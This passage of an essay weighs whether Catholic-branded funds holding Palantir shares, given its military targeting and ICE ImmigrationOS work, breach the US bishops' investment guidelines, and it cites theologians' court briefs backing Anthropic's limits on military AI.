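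- Nations must work together on rules that curb the arms race and protect civilians and infrastructure.

An investor can ask a company to meet the first two conditions, but the third is mainly a task for governments. The Vatican pursued the third in the same month as the bishops' vote by submitting a position paper on lethal autonomous weapons to a UN conference in Geneva, as Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports.

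A fully autonomous drone that chose its own victims would clearly violate the second condition. Software that recommends a target to an officer is a harder case. The officer still decides, but he may approve recommendations without much thought if he has a hundred to review in an hour. An investor would need to know how long officers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one, but armies rarely publish such figures.

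### What Palantir does

Palantir's main military product, Gotham, combines information from satellites, drones, informants and databases so that analysts can search it in one place. The company advertises an "AI-powered kill chain." A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage, and the software is meant to speed up those steps.

In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to pick out possible targets in images and other data. The Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. The system grew out of Project Maven, the program Google left after its employees protested. Ukraine also uses Palantir's software to find Russian targets and to plan land mine clearance.

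Palantir is open about the purpose of this work. When it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2020, it told investors that its software is "used to target terrorists and to keep soldiers safe." Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told shareholders in 2024 that its products "bring violence and death to our enemies," according to The Nerve, a British news outlet.

Palantir's most disputed work is for Israel. The company announced a partnership with Israel's defense ministry in January 2024. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that campaigns against the company's work, profiles it in *Palantir Technologies Inc*. The profile treats Karp's public remark that the dead were "mostly terrorists" as an admission that Palantir is involved in killing Palestinians. It also cites a biography of Karp that describes the Israeli military using the software in raids that freed hostages.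 Palantir has denied any connection with Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza. The remark and the biography are good evidence that the Israeli military uses Palantir's software, but they do not establish which strikes the software contributed to.

According to the government's contract documents, the best source on Palantir's immigration work, ICE agreed in April 2025 to pay the company about $30 million for a system named ImmigrationOS. ICE wanted the system to help select and apprehend people for deportation, track those who leave voluntarily, and follow each case from start to finish. Palantir had worked for ICE for about a decade, but in 2020 it told Amnesty International that it had chosen not to contract directly with the branch that carries out deportations, partly because of the risk of disproportionate enforcement. The 2025 contract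 is hard to reconcile with that position.

Critics objected to Palantir's work for ICE long before ImmigrationOS. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Human rights risk briefing*, an older guide for investors, argues that Palantir's products greatly increase ICE's capacity to identify, detain and deport people, and therefore the number of people whose rights the agency violates. This argument does not depend on Palantir having detained anyone itself, and it resembles the doctrine of cooperation with evil, in which a contribution matters more when the wrongdoer could not easily manage without it.

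Palantir replies that it sells software to elected governments, which own the data and decide how to use it. It says its products restrict which officials can see a record and log every search, so that supervisors can detect abuse. These features protect people from a rogue employee, but they do little when the government's own policy is harmful. Karp also argues that Western democracies need better weapons than their enemies and that engineers should help provide them. That is a serious argument for the company's work in Ukraine, but it has little to do with helping the government find immigrants in Ohio.

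### Which Catholic funds own Palantir

On 24 November 2026, six days after the bishops' vote, Pan and Iain Overton reported that at least six Catholic-branded exchange-traded and mutual funds held Palantir shares. The "millions" in their headline refers to military AI firms in general, not only Palantir.

The MoA Catholic Values Index Fund, from the insurer Mutual of America, tracks S&P's Catholic version of the S&P 500, which removes companies on the basis of the USCCB's guidelines. Palantir joined the S&P 500 in September 2024. GuruFocus' *MoA Catholic Values Index Fund PLTR Holdings History* records the fund's first purchase in the following quarter, and by 31 March 2025 the fund owned 314 shares worth $26,500. The fund bought Palantir because the company had entered the main index and passed S&P's Catholic screens, so nobody at the fund had to decide that it was a good Catholic investment.

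The position was 0.37 percent of the fund's portfolio, so a parish with $10,000 in the fund had $37 in Palantir. GuruFocus is a commercial data site, and its figure is more than a year older than Pan and Overton's report. Investors can check what a Catholic fund owns now with the fund itself. Most exchange-traded funds publish their holdings daily, and mutual funds report theirs regularly to the SEC.

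Financial duty is a weak reason for keeping a position this small. Palantir makes up 0.37 percent of the portfolio, so leaving it out would lower the fund's return by about a third of a percentage point in a year when the shares doubled. GuruFocus puts the fund's gain on the shares at 142 percent, which is only about $26,000 on a portfolio of roughly $7 million.

Legal & General, a large British asset manager with no religious mission, gave the usual defense of such holdings in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It said that its role is to follow its clients' mandates and that its Palantir shares are "part of broad, global market indices." A Catholic index fund can say the same, but its clients chose it because they wanted something other than the broad market. Their mandate includes Catholic teaching, so the index provider needs a reason based on that teaching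 to keep Palantir.

Legal & General's asset management business also supported the sisters' 2026 proposal for a human rights assessment at Palantir, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. It kept the shares its index required and used them to ask for information, as a Catholic fund could.

### The theologians' court briefs

Catholic moral theologians have twice supported Anthropic, an AI company that restricted the military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on their use in autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

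In March 2026 a group of theologians and ethicists argued that Anthropic had acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen," as OSV News' *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown* (2026) reports. They based their objection to mass surveillance on Catholic teaching about privacy and subsidiarity. Western Kentucky Catholic (2026) quotes their argument that lethal autonomous systems "problematically obscure human agency" by shifting responsibility from people to machines.

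In October, Catholic theologians asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Spirit FM's *Catholic moral theologians urge federal court to support 'clear boundaries'* quotes their call for "defined normative boundaries" on the use of AI in warfare. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials also urged a rehearing. One argument made to the court was that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, which answers the objection that moral limits weaken national defense. The coverage reached Catholics in Brazil through Payne (2026), *Teólogos católicos pedem limites para uso de inteligência artificial na guerra*, in the newspaper *Gazeta do Povo*.

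The theologians speak for themselves, not the bishops, and their dispute is about Anthropic's limits rather than Palantir's products, but their argument is useful to a Palantir shareholder. They defend limits on military AI, which would allow a Catholic to invest in some of it. They also hold a supplier responsible for the uses it permits, even when the customer is the government. Anthropic's and Palantir's businesses also overlap. In November 2024, they announced that Palantir would offer Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies. A shareholder can fairly ask Palantir which uses it would refuse to support, and what it would do if a government insisted.

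### Do the holdings break the guidelines?

The guidelines bind only the USCCB, but a fund must keep its own promises to investors, so whether it can hold Palantir depends partly on its prospectus. A manager who promised to track an index has to keep Palantir until the index provider removes it, while one who promised to apply the USCCB's guidelines has to interpret them and decide whether they rule Palantir out.

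The weapons policy (III.1) gives little support to the reading that Catholic funds breach the guidelines by holding Palantir, because it covers manufacturers of prohibited weapons and Palantir sells software. A critic could argue that targeting software is as much a part of a modern weapon as its warhead, but most of the weapons Palantir's software guides are conventional, and the USCCB allows investment in those.

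The 2021 policy on human rights is a more promising basis for objecting to Palantir. As Grabowski describes it, the USCCB would consider divesting from companies that violate their workers' rights or collaborate with governments that consistently do so. If "do so" covers any violation of human rights, critics of ICE or of Israel's conduct in Gaza could apply the policy to Palantir, but if it covers only workers' rights, Palantir's contracts fall outside the policy. In either case, the policy only requires the USCCB to consider divesting, so a manager could comply by considering it carefully and keeping the shares.

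The 2026 AI exclusion provides the best argument for a breach. Palantir designs and develops AI, so the exclusion applies if its technology fails to safeguard human dignity. In November 2025 the bishops declared that they "oppose the indiscriminate mass deportation of people," and ImmigrationOS helps the government select people to deport. Someone who accepts both the bishops' judgment of the policy and ICE's description of the software has a strong case for exclusion. A defender could reply that better data might make deportation less indiscriminate, for example by directing agents to people with criminal convictions. Whether it does depends on how ICE uses the system, which a human rights assessment would examine.

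**The holdings conflict with the spirit of the guidelines.** Under this reading, a fund may own Palantir but must try to influence it. Policy III.2 calls for engagement with technology companies linked to warfare, and Grabowski writes that an investor who assigns its votes to management is in effect voting for the status quo. An index fund that bought Palantir automatically and never raised a concern would satisfy the bishops' screens but ignore the rest of their strategy.

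This reading is the easiest to test because American funds have to report their votes to the SEC each year. Reports covering Palantir's June 2026 meeting were due by the end of August, so a diocese can look up whether its fund supported the sisters' proposal. Funds can also file proposals themselves. If the MoA fund kept its 314 shares for another year, it would meet the ownership requirement for filing one under the SEC's current rule.

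A fund that voted for the assessment can reasonably defend keeping its shares until Palantir's 2027 meeting, since Palantir's refusal so far doesn't prove that shareholder pressure will fail. A fund that voted against it, or did not vote, would struggle to explain what was Catholic about its ownership. Calling itself Catholic makes the problem worse, because people may take the fund's holdings as a sign of what the Church accepts.

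**The holdings are permitted.** Catholic teaching accepts that governments may defend their people by force and, within limits, regulate immigration, so the 2021 text allows investment in companies that arm legitimate military and police forces. If a fund may hold shares in a company that makes artillery shells, it would be strange to forbid shares in one whose software helps gunners avoid hitting a hospital. In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) describes feeling torn between his faith and his profession. The phrase "responsible military AI" in his title expresses the view that a defender of these holdings needs, which is that some military uses of AI are legitimate and should be governed well.

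The defense is strongest for Ukraine, which is resisting an invasion and where Palantir's software also helps clear mines. It is weaker where critics have credible evidence of indiscriminate killing, because the permission covers only legitimate military use, and not every use by a government is legitimate. The defense also assumes that Palantir's software makes attacks more accurate. But the software might also help an army strike many more targets, so civilian deaths could rise even if each strike is more precise.

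The first reading goes too far on Palantir's military work, because the 2021 text permitted such investments if the investor engaged with the company. Palantir's immigration work is harder for the funds to defend, because the bishops have condemned the policy that the software serves and have since adopted an exclusion broad enough to cover that work. Independent Catholic News reported the complaint by the sisters and their partners that investors have little insight into how Palantir assesses risks to human rights. Fund managers who want to keep the shares under the 2026 text have the same problem, since they would have to show, without the assessment that Palantir refuses to carry out, that the technology safeguards dignity.
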